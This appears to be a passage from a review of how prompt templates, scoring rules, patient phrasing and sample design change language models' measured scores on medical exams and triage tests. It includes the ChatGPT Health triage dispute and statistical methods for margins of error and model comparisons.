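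The sample letter cannot explain all of these gains. Under the old instruction, Qwen3.5-9B scored 2.4% on the English medical exam and 1.1% on the English dental exam, but 74.4% on the Polish medical exam. The questions have five options, so a model that always answered B would score about 20%. Scores near 2% suggest the program could not read the replies. On the five Polish exams, the new instruction raised Qwen3.5-9B's average by only about two points. Lasik and colleagues removed the sample letter and constrained the output at the same time, so their totals do not show how much each change contributed.

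### Requests for reasoning

Asking MedGemma to reason turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, for a net loss of 5.7 points. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the model had already learned patterns of medical reasoning in training, and that writing out the steps gave it chances to abandon a correct answer. When asked which drug treats acute gout, the model correctly chose colchicine if it replied with only a letter. With reasoning, it described colchicine as effective for acute attacks and then discussed side effects, but its recorded answer was allopurinol.

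The scoring is another possible explanation. The program recorded the first valid letter in each reply, and replies could not exceed 256 tokens. In one published example, an infant has white patches in the mouth and the right answer is D, candidiasis. MedGemma began discussing the options in order, starting with "A) Tuberculosis", and ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, so the program recorded A. It also recorded A in the other two failures that the paper prints with their options. Sadanandan and Behzadan note that the program found no usable letter in only 2.1% of the reasoning replies, but that figure does not include replies from which it took the wrong letter.

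Asking models to reason has helped in other studies. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on MedCalc-Bench by about 14 points, as the previous section described. It has also helped in triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* compared an ordinary prompt with two modelled on how people reason in practice. Models usually recommend more care than a patient needs, and with the ordinary prompt they recognised only 13.4% of the cases that could be managed at home. The two new prompts raised this to 24.6% and 29.8%, while accuracy on the two emergency cases fell from 100% to 99% and 98%.

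The second example is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University. They told models to reason as a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone should see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.3%, the two highest scores in the paper, though each comes from a single run.

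These studies differ from the MedGemma one in several ways. MedGemma 4B is small and specialised, and it had only 256 tokens to reason in. Many MedMCQA questions also ask for a single fact, such as which cranial nerve is the longest, so they need little reasoning. MedCalc-Bench needs a calculation, and triage needs a judgement about several facts at once. Models that already reason before answering, such as o3 Mini, have less to gain from being asked to. Under the Macquarie triage instruction, Claude Opus scored 81.7% with extended reasoning on and 86.7% with it off, though this gap also comes from one run.

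### Choosing the most probable option

An evaluator can avoid reading the reply altogether. Sadanandan and Behzadan call their version of this cloze scoring, and it takes one pass through the model:

1. The evaluator gives the model the question and its options, ending the prompt at the point where the answer letter should come.
2. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token.
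3. The evaluator looks up the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and ignores the rest.
4. The option with the highest of the four probabilities counts as the model's answer.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "The", 0.15 to B, 0.08 to A, 0.04 to D and 0.01 to C. If it writes freely at temperature 0, its reply starts with "The", and a program has to search the rest for a letter. Cloze scoring picks B directly. Software normally uses the logarithms of the probabilities (−1.9 for B and −2.5 for A), which are in the same order.

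With this method, MedGemma 4B scored 51.8%, 4.2 points above its best result from a written reply, and its position bias almost disappeared. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 64.5% on 1,000 questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan take this as a sign that the larger model knows much more than its replies show, but they compare the 64.5% with its 38.2% on a different test, PubMedQA. They never ran the larger model on MedMCQA with an ordinary prompt.

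The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also measures those probabilities rather than the reply a doctor or patient would read.

### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in published studies comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six non-medical tests, with 12 templates for each. They scored most replies twice, once with the usual automatic method and once with a model judge that compared the reply with the correct answer. On multiple-choice tests, the automatic method was to pick the option with the highest likelihood, much as in cloze scoring.

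With automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings also varied less across templates with the judge. The table shows the mean Spearman correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates.

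| Test | Option likelihood | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A judge is not always necessary. On a set of mathematics problems, the automatic method treated equivalent expressions as equal, and both methods gave a correlation of 0.96 across all seven models.

Some of the clinical results fit this argument well. The Polish exam scores near 2% are almost certainly due to failures to read the answers. In Hariprasad's test of small models, Phi-3 Mini got 43 fewer MedQA questions right with the roleplay prompt than with the direct one, and 10.5% of its replies had no valid answer. If that percentage covers all five prompt styles, it is about 105 replies, enough to explain the whole loss if most of them came from the roleplay prompt. The argument also casts some doubt on the swings that Ceballos Arroyo and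 colleagues found, because they too used the probability of the first word. Their measure, AUROC, gives partial protection because it does not change if an instruction makes "yes" less likely for every patient equally.

Hua and colleagues' criticism of option likelihood is compatible with the MedGemma result, where that kind of scoring came out best. A template that requires a full sentence, or labels the options with numbers, can make the letters A to D unlikely as the next token, and their relative probabilities may then mean little. Sadanandan and Behzadan report one cloze score for each model, so their study does not show how stable the method is across templates.

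However, a better rule for extracting answers seems unlikely to account for the 14 points that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained on MedCalc-Bench by working through the calculations. Hua and colleagues' own data also show that a stable average can hide answers that vary between templates. When people graded Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA questions, the results were the same under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions.

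### Multiple choice and open questions

A model can sometimes find the right option by eliminating the others. Lasik and colleagues tested this by rewriting 68% of a set of more than 38,000 exam questions. In some, they replaced the right answer with "none of the answers is correct". In others, they removed options that combined several statements, so the model had to list every true statement itself. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered ones. Among the medical models, MedGemma 27B dropped from 60.8% to 14.1% and OpenBioLLM-70B from 57.4% to 26.7%, so OpenBioLLM overtook MedGemma.

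The altered questions also introduced a bias, because "none of the answers" is always correct and a model that always chose it would score 100%. MediPhi, a small medical model, answered about 60% of these questions correctly in Polish, compared with 30% to 42% of the originals. Lasik and colleagues attribute this result to the model's tendency to pick that option.

They also removed the options from some questions and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the open-ended answers. The top score was 63.1%. Agreement between the judge and medical experts was 0.65 (Cohen's kappa). The experts usually penalised invented medical terms and errors in unnecessary material, while model judges tended to accept both if the response contained the expected answer.

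### The ChatGPT Health triage dispute

An argument over these choices became public in 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., Nature Medicine, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service within days of its launch. The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down or exaggerated the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 prompts.

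Each prompt required a short explanation, one letter and a confidence rating. The letters ran from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The template required the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

ChatGPT Health chose a level below D in 33 of 64 replies (51.6%) to clear emergencies. Those replies covered only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The service chose C in 28 of the 32 asthma replies and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis replies. The team later added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies. Including those replies lowers the miss rate to 17% (33 of 192).

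The confidence ratings did not help identify the errors. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the study, confidence did not predict accuracy among replies to the same vignette. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), a similar test, 95.6% of confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a reply on X from a member of OpenAI's health team, who objected that the researchers had required one multiple-choice answer after one message and had prevented the model from asking questions. The reply added that about 85% of the missed emergencies came from a single scenario, which matches the 28 of 33 in the study. When OpenAI reran the test and let the model reply naturally, the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently worrying cases. The quoted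 passage does not report what advice the patients would eventually have received, so it is unclear whether the model would have sent them to hospital.

A reviewer raised the same concerns before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely, then sorting its replies into levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it made the results easy to classify, and listed the restriction as a limitation. They had tested no other prompts. The reviewer also noted that 960 prompts are not 960 independent tests if the variants barely change the answers.

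Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tested the effect of the format directly. They ran the 60 released vignettes through six leading models, using the original prompts and versions rewritten as a patient might type them. For each, they compared replies that had to include a letter with free-text replies, which two model judges sorted into the four levels. The last column shows how often replies to the four emergency vignettes fell below D.

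| Message | Reply | Accuracy, all vignettes (%) | Emergencies below D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original prompt | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |

For these models, requiring a letter led to fewer missed emergencies, contrary to OpenAI's objection. An earlier version of the preprint made a claim similar to OpenAI's because the models did 6.4 points better with natural messages in a first experiment on 17 other scenarios. The team no longer makes that claim in general form. The first experiment changed the system prompt and the answer format at the same time, and some of its patient messages left out measurements.

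The free-text replies do support OpenAI's point about conversation. In the patient-style, free-text condition, every emergency reply graded below D received a C, and these replies typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once and going to the emergency department if they were high or the patient could not check. The judges had to reduce that plan to one letter. When the models got the same message and were told to answer with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs. Using a judge here made the results depend more on the format, whereas Hua and colleagues found the opposite. A judge works best when a reply contains one definite answer to compare with the key, but about 60% of the free-text replies made the advice depend on something the model did not yet know.

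The Macquarie team tested models through developer interfaces, not through the consumer product ChatGPT Health, so the results do not show how that product would have performed. The tests also did not include a conversation in which the patient answers the model's questions. The correct answer for the asthma case is open to dispute, because the one physician who audited the replies disagreed with the D label.

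In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the original 960 prompts to OpenEvidence. Two of the team had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence missed 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, and all of its misses were in prompts without measurements. It recommended too much care for 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health.

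It also declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 replies. Jia and colleagues excluded those and reported an accuracy of 71.3%, or about 320 correct answers, on the 449 remaining replies to vignettes with a single correct level. ChatGPT Health never refused and got 318 of the 480 right, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. If refusals count as errors, the two services' overall accuracy is about 67% and 66%.

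## How the clinical question itself is phrased

The experiments so far mostly changed the instructions, answer format and solved examples that the evaluator writes around a case. The clinical query, meaning the question in the user's own words, also varies. Exam questions give the relevant facts in full sentences and in a standard order. Clinicians type in shorthand and leave out what they already know. Patients misspell words, mix worries with symptoms, and may not know which facts matter.

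Here is one invented case in three phrasings. In the style of an exam, it reads:

> A 46-year-old woman has had pain and swelling in her left calf for two days. Three weeks ago she had her gallbladder removed under general anaesthetic, and she takes a combined contraceptive pill. Her left calf is 4 cm bigger around than the right, with pitting oedema and tenderness along the deep veins. She is not short of breath. What is the most appropriate next investigation?

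A doctor who has just examined her might type (2/7 means two days and 3/52 means three weeks):

> 46F L calf pain + swelling 2/7, 3/52 post lap chole, on COCP. d-dimer or straight to USS?

And the patient might write:

> hi my leg has been realy sore since tuesday and its a bit puffy. probably just pulled somthing?? im on the pill if that matters. can it wait til next week

The main worry is a blood clot in a deep vein. The exam version contains enough detail to show that she needs an ultrasound of her leg. The doctor's version omits the examination findings but mentions the operation, which raises the risk of a clot. The patient's version omits the operation and includes a harmless explanation. A good reply to her would ask about recent surgery and breathlessness, and tell her to see a doctor the same day.

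### How physicians enter a case

Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, studied what physicians type when they have a written case in front of them. In earlier research, a chatbot that received the whole case scored higher than physicians who worked on the same case with the chatbot's help. Siden and colleagues suspected that the physicians had given it too little information. They interviewed 22 US physicians who had worked through practice cases with GPT-4, and identified four patterns:

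- copy-pasters, who pasted in the whole case
- selective copy-pasters, who pasted only the parts they thought relevant
- summarisers, who described the case in their own words
- searchers, who typed short queries, as they would into a search engine.

The team then sorted chat logs from two randomised trials into these patterns. The logs covered 95 diagnostic cases and 158 management cases, in which the physician decided what to do next for the patient. Copy-pasting and searching were the most common patterns, and no pattern was associated with higher scores on either kind of case.

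That result does not mean that GPT-4 answers equally well with less information, because the graders marked the physicians' final answers, not the chatbot's replies. Physicians also chose how to query the chatbot, so those who typed a short query may already have known most of the answer. One physician who tried two methods felt that the chatbot picked up details from the full case that the physician's own summary had missed. Most evaluations send the model the full case, as copy-pasters do but searchers do not.

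### Changes to gender, tone and typing

Researchers isolate the effect of phrasing by making controlled changes to a message, called perturbations, that leave the medical facts alone. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) applied nine perturbations to 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages to change the patient's gender or tone, and simple text-editing rules made the other changes. In the "uncertain" version of one message, "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash", while the "colourful" version began with "Oh god".

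GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every message three times. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each reply advised self-care at home, a visit to a clinic or emergency department, and a test or referral. Advice varies even between runs of the same message, so the team subtracted the rate of change between repeated runs of the original message. The table shows the extra changes, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

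| Perturbation | Self-care | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

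The advice tended to shift towards less care. Switches to self-care were 6.5 points more common with the colourful tone than between repeated runs, and switches that contradicted clinicians' advice were 5.9 points more common. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so an average score would not have shown the shift.

A further check at temperature 0 is hard to interpret because the paper's text gives the rate of change for unaltered messages as zero, while its results table gives 24%. If 24% is the right baseline, the colourful tone added only 1.5 percentage points to the changes in self-care advice, and swapping the gender added 8.5.

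The team also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, presented as the original text, as a conversation of one or several questions with a simulated patient, and as a summary of the conversation. Clinicians had written these cases, so the team left out the changes of tone. The seven remaining perturbations lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in the longer conversations and 7.5 points on the original text, so the conversational format added almost nothing to the loss. The perturbations also had similar effects, each lowering accuracy by 5 to 9 points. On the original text, changing every letter to lower case lowered accuracy as much as swapping the patient's gender (7.7 points each). A cause common to all the altered runs may explain this better than seven separate weaknesses, though the published results do not identify one.

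### Rewordings checked for meaning

A language model that rewrites a medical question can change its meaning by accident. Software that scores the similarity of two texts may not notice, because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" are almost the same string of words. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, therefore built a stricter check:

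1. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 200 diagnostic questions in ten ways each, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, or reframing the final question.
2. Three language inference models, which estimate whether one text logically implies another, compared each rewording with the original. A rewording passed if at least two of the three found that each text implied the other.
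3. Two model judges and a clinician reviewed the 1,776 rewordings that passed, and the clinician looked again at those that the judges had rejected. This left 1,761.

Sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters then answered every version. The team took the most probable answer letter as the model's answer, much as in cloze scoring, so there was no random variation between runs to account for. On average, the models changed their answers on 7% to 17% of the rewordings, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Reframing the question and translating clinical terms into everyday language caused the most changes, while expanding abbreviations or switching between active and passive sentences caused few.

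The team also measured the share of questions that a model got right in some wordings and wrong in others. This share ranged from 15% to 37%, much higher than the average rate of change, because one differing version is enough for a question to count. Like the spread between templates, it can only rise as an evaluator adds more wordings. A consistent model could still be inaccurate, as Gemma 2 was in Hariprasad's test. Qwen2.5 1.5B had the lowest share on the MedQA questions, at 15%, but got only 29% of the original questions right.

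Nine of the models had medical training, and seven of those had a general counterpart of the same size and family. When questions were reworded, the medical model changed its answer less often than its counterpart in four of the seven pairs on DiagnosisQA, but in only one on MedQA. Most differences were small. The only one with a p-value below 0.05 was on MedQA, where the medical version of Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer on about 5 percentage points more of the rewordings than the general version did. Even if no real differences existed, 14 comparisons would produce at least one such result about half the time.

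The team ran the models in a compressed form that uses less memory, which also affected the results. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 7% of the DiagnosisQA rewordings in this form, compared with 3% at full precision.

Patients also ask leading questions. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed in slant, such as whether a treatment is safe or dangerous for a condition. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered them from the same clinical trial abstracts, and a model judged whether the two answers agreed about the evidence. The answers agreed in 72.0% of pairs with opposite slants, compared with 76.2% when a model answered the same positive question twice.

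The slant therefore reduced agreement by about four points. The other 24 points of disagreement came from ordinary variation between runs and any inconsistency in the judge. The gap widened to about eight points in conversations where the patient kept pressing the same view. Using plain rather than technical language made no significant difference, but the models did not have to find the evidence themselves. A patient's choice of words could matter more if the system used those words to search for papers.

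### Typing errors and missing words

Whether a typing error matters depends on the word it affects. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns a clinician's question into a search of a table of trial results. Writing the question in lower case, or with brand names or abbreviations, changed the share of exactly correct answers by −0.3 to +1.3 percentage points, while a typing error in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points.

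*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested much heavier noise on a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model for analysing medical text. The models identified the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by disease, and answered questions about clinical notes. Joshi added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("heel" for "heal"), or removed words, at three levels each. The highest level of typing errors affected half of the characters, far more than a tired patient would produce.

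Joshi reports that performance improved or stayed within 5% of the original in 151 of 270 scenarios, and fell by more than half in 15. But these scenarios count each run once for every metric, such as accuracy and F1. Another of Joshi's tables covers 72 combinations of model, task and noise. Performance improved or held steady in 40 of them and collapsed in four, all after the removal of words.

A score can also improve for the wrong reason. One test abstract described gallbladder cancer, which the answer key listed as a digestive disease. The model called it a neoplasm (a tumour), a reasonable reading that counted as an error. When Joshi altered key terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model answered "digestive system disease" and received credit.

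### Urgency and attitude to risk

In *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) used six invented emergencies, such as pneumonia that progresses to sepsis, to test the effects of phrasing. Each case had three stages, and at each stage three open models (DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B) assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving antibiotics or moving the patient to intensive care. Harada wrote a neutral prompt and 20 variants that changed features such as its urgency, politeness, tone, intended audience or attitude to risk.

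The comparison used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. For every model, the variants changed the actions more than the diagnoses. At the last stage, the model's preferred action differed from its choice under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons. Differences were larger at the last stage than at the first. Each model carried the earlier conversation forward, so an early difference could affect later answers.

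Some of this is ordinary variation. Harada ran every prompt three times at a temperature of 0.2 but published only comparisons between each variant and the neutral prompt, not between runs of the neutral prompt. Harada also did not assess whether the actions were medically right. Some changes may have been appropriate, since a doctor who asks a colleague to avoid missing a severe illness expects more cautious advice.

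### When a changed answer is correct

A changed answer is a fault if both phrasings give the same clinical information and call for the same response. If a model recommends an ultrasound scan for a woman with a swollen calf, it should still do so when the doctor writes "L" for "left" or types in capitals. If the model recommends a scan for one version and rest for the other, at least one answer is wrong.

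The patient's message, however, leaves out the operation, so asking about recent surgery is a better reply than naming a test. An evaluator who still accepts only "ultrasound" would mark down the better reply. The same problem affected the Macquarie triage experiment, where some patient-style messages left out measurements. Each phrasing therefore needs its own answer key, which a clinician should write from that message alone.

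Rewording can also add information. If the woman writes that her leg is "agony", she is describing a more severe symptom, and advice to seek care sooner may be right. Gender can matter even in conditions that affect both sexes. A man with a urinary infection usually needs a longer course of antibiotics than a woman with the same symptoms. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer before changing the patient's gender, but such a filter can miss subtler differences.

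In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to judge, for both the original and reworded cases, whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The team then repeated its analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after rewording. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original cases and its average change in accuracy on the cases with stable advice.

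| Model | Accuracy, original wording (%) | Change after rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9 | −13.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1 | −10.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2 | −1.3 |

The −10.9 for DeepSeek-R1 is the average of its published changes on the three questions (−0.7, −12.5 and −19.5). The paper gives its overall change as −14.2, which does not match that average.

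The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but this is partly because the team kept only the cases where the majority's answer stayed the same. The models' losses in accuracy are better evidence, since the team did not select cases by how the models behaved. Still, two messages can get the same yes-or-no advice without being clinically equivalent, because a patient who sounds more distressed might need the same clinic visit, only sooner.

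### Which studies compare rankings

None of these studies ranks the models separately under each phrasing. *The Medium is the Message* reports changes in advice and accuracy, and how often the models agreed with one another. Alkaeed and colleagues give accuracy only for the original questions, so the effect of their rewordings on the models' ranking is unknown. Yun and colleagues measured consistency, Joshi measured how much each model's scores changed, and Harada measured the distance from a neutral prompt. Siden and colleagues studied a single model.

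The figures in *Sense and Sensitivity* allow a rough estimate of how rewording changes the ranking. Subtracting the losses in the table from the original scores leaves GPT-4o first but puts Llama 3.3 ahead of Qwen2.5 and MedGemma ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Llama trailed Qwen by 0.2 points on the original wording and lost 9.5 points less after rewording. MedGemma trailed DeepSeek-R1 by 3.9 points and lost 9.6 points less. The original scores and the losses come from different sets of cases, so the exact scores after rewording are uncertain, but both differences in loss are much larger than the original gaps.

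MedGemma's stability is not necessarily a strength, because it may come partly from favouring one answer, as LLaVA-Med's did on chest X-rays. The average of MedGemma's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases was 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

These five models are also well behind current ones. The newer models Xia tested varied little in accuracy when the patient's voice changed, so swaps as large as those in *Sense and Sensitivity* seem less likely among them.

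## Which cases are sampled, how many, and how often they are run

A model's score also depends on which cases the evaluator picked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the evaluator could have asked. Readers usually want to know how the model would do on the whole pool, and its score on the test only estimates that.

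### The margin of error of one score

If each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score A on n independent cases is

SE = √[A × (1 − A) / n]

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. At 90% accuracy, the margin is 5.9 points with 100 cases, 2.6 points with 500, and 1.6 points with all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. For grades that can be fractions, as on HealthBench, Miller divides the standard deviation of the grades by √n instead.

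Evaluators often save money by testing on part of a large case set. The margin-of-error formula holds for a random subset, but the first 500 questions in a file may all come from one exam or specialty. A random subset depends on a starting number called the seed, and the same software with the same seed will draw the same subset again. If the only aim is to estimate the score on the full MedQA test set, a random sample of 500 has a smaller margin of error, about 2.1 points, because it contains 39% of the questions.

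A seed helps another team only if that team also has the full list of cases. One of the 2026 comparisons involving OpenEvidence also tested UpToDate, a clinical reference service. In a news article for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Spichak (2026) quotes UpToDate's objection to the study's "limited, non-reproducible sample". The researchers had published their grading rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set.

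### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose two models answer the same 500 cases, and model 1 gets 90% right and model 2 gets 88%. The two margins of error overlap, but comparing them wastes information, because both models saw the same cases and probably found many of the same ones hard. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which one model was right and the other wrong. If b cases favour model 1 and c favour model 2, the test statistic is

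(b − c)² / (b + c)

A large value means that a split this uneven would rarely happen if the models were equally good. Suppose 30 cases favour model 1 and 20 favour model 2, which gives the two-point gap. The statistic is 100/50 = 2, and p is about 0.16. With twice as many cases and the same proportions, 60 favour model 1 and 40 favour model 2, so the statistic is 400/100 = 4 and p is about 0.046.

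That second result is less secure than it looks. The exact version of the test, which calculates the probability of each split as if it came from coin tosses, gives p-values of 0.20 and 0.057. Evaluators should prefer the exact version when the models differ on only a few cases.

The same pairing gives a margin of error for the gap itself. With 500 cases and a 30–20 split, the paired margin is 2.8 points, against 3.9 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Readers of a published table seldom know on how many cases two models differ. However, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on many tests, the variance (the standard error squared) of the paired gap is close to the variance of a single model's score, so readers can use the latter as an estimate. Here that would give a margin of 2.6 points.

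A small subset can put the weaker model ahead. Suppose only model 1 is right on 6% of a large pool of questions and only model 2 on 4%, the same proportions as above. Model 2 would lead in about 7% of random samples of 500 and about 21% of samples of 100. An evaluator who tried several seeds could find one that favoured either model, so they should fix the seed before seeing any scores.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect a gap of a given size. Under his example assumptions, detecting a three-point gap 80% of the time takes about 969 questions. With the 6% and 4% figures above, detecting a two-point gap would take about 1,950 questions, more than the whole MedQA test set.

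A ranking of ten models contains 45 pairs, so a few differences will probably pass a 5% significance test by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across every pair, including those a paper might leave out. One of its methods, Holm's, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

### Prompts that share a scenario

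These formulas assume independent cases. Prompts that vary one scenario are not independent, because a model that misjudges a patient described as a man will probably misjudge the same patient described as a woman. The design effect measures how much precision this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the grades of two prompts from the same scenario. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

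The triage test of ChatGPT Health used 960 prompts built from 30 scenarios, so m, the number of prompts per scenario, is 32. The table shows the effective sample size of 960 such prompts for different values of ρ, with the margin of error at 90% accuracy.

| ρ | Design effect | Independent cases | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 960 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 234 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 93 | 6.1 |
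| 0.5 | 16.5 | 58 | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 25.8 | 37 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 32 | 30 | 10.7 |

Adding more variants of the same scenarios hardly helps. At ρ = 0.5, doubling the variants to 64 per scenario raises the total to 1,920 prompts but increases the effective sample size only from 58 independent cases to 59.

Miller measured the effect on real data from Anthropic models. One test, MGSM, consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error was 0.86 points when he treated the 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points when he accounted for their grouping by problem. The 2,500 questions thus gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. At the same correlation, the 960 triage prompts would give about as much precision as 100 independent cases. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the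 grouping tripled the standard error.

An evaluator can account for this without knowing ρ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy for a test with several paraphrases of each question. The evaluator draws questions at random, each with all its paraphrases, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. Repeated runs of one prompt need the same treatment, because running 100 questions ten times each still tests the model on only 100 questions.

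### Cases, templates and runs together

Suppose an evaluator puts n cases into each of k templates and sends every resulting prompt r times. Statisticians call this a fully crossed design, and the variance of a model's average score is

σ²(case)/n + σ²(template)/k + σ²(case × template)/(nk) + σ²(run)/(nkr)

- σ²(case) is the variance due to some cases being harder than others.
- σ²(template) is the variance due to some templates raising or lowering the score on all cases together.
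- σ²(case × template) covers templates that help on some cases and hurt on others.
- σ²(run) is the variation between repeated runs of one prompt.

This is a simpler form of the equation in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which is for tests that may also vary the temperature and the judge. It comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing used to estimate how far a score would hold under other, equally acceptable conditions.

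Adding cases shrinks every term except σ²(template)/k, which does not contain n. An example model has an accuracy of about 90% and invented variances of 0.06 for cases, 0.0004 for templates, 0.01 for the interaction and 0.02 for runs. The template variance corresponds to a standard deviation of two percentage points between templates. The table compares ways of using about 5,000 prompts with a small test of 500.

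| Cases | Templates | Runs | Prompts sent | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.6 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,273 | 4 | 1 | 5,092 | 2.4 |

With one template, the margin of error would be 3.9 points even with an unlimited number of cases. An evaluator who used 5,000 cases and ignored the template term would report a margin of 0.8 points.

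Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. He had three model judges score 4,676 of these contests, each with five versions of the judging prompt. An ordinary 95% interval, built from one judge and one prompt, should contain the average over all judges and prompts 95% of the time. With 100 contests per model it came close to that rate, but with 2,000 it contained the average only 78% of the time, because more data made the interval narrower without moving its centre closer to the average.

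The variance due to the template can also be small. Messing tested three models on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, with four wordings that kept the task and answer format the same. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance, compared with about 80% for differences between questions. That share is for scores averaged over four prompts and 200 questions, so it would be larger with one prompt and more questions. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which did not ask for a letter, because many replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

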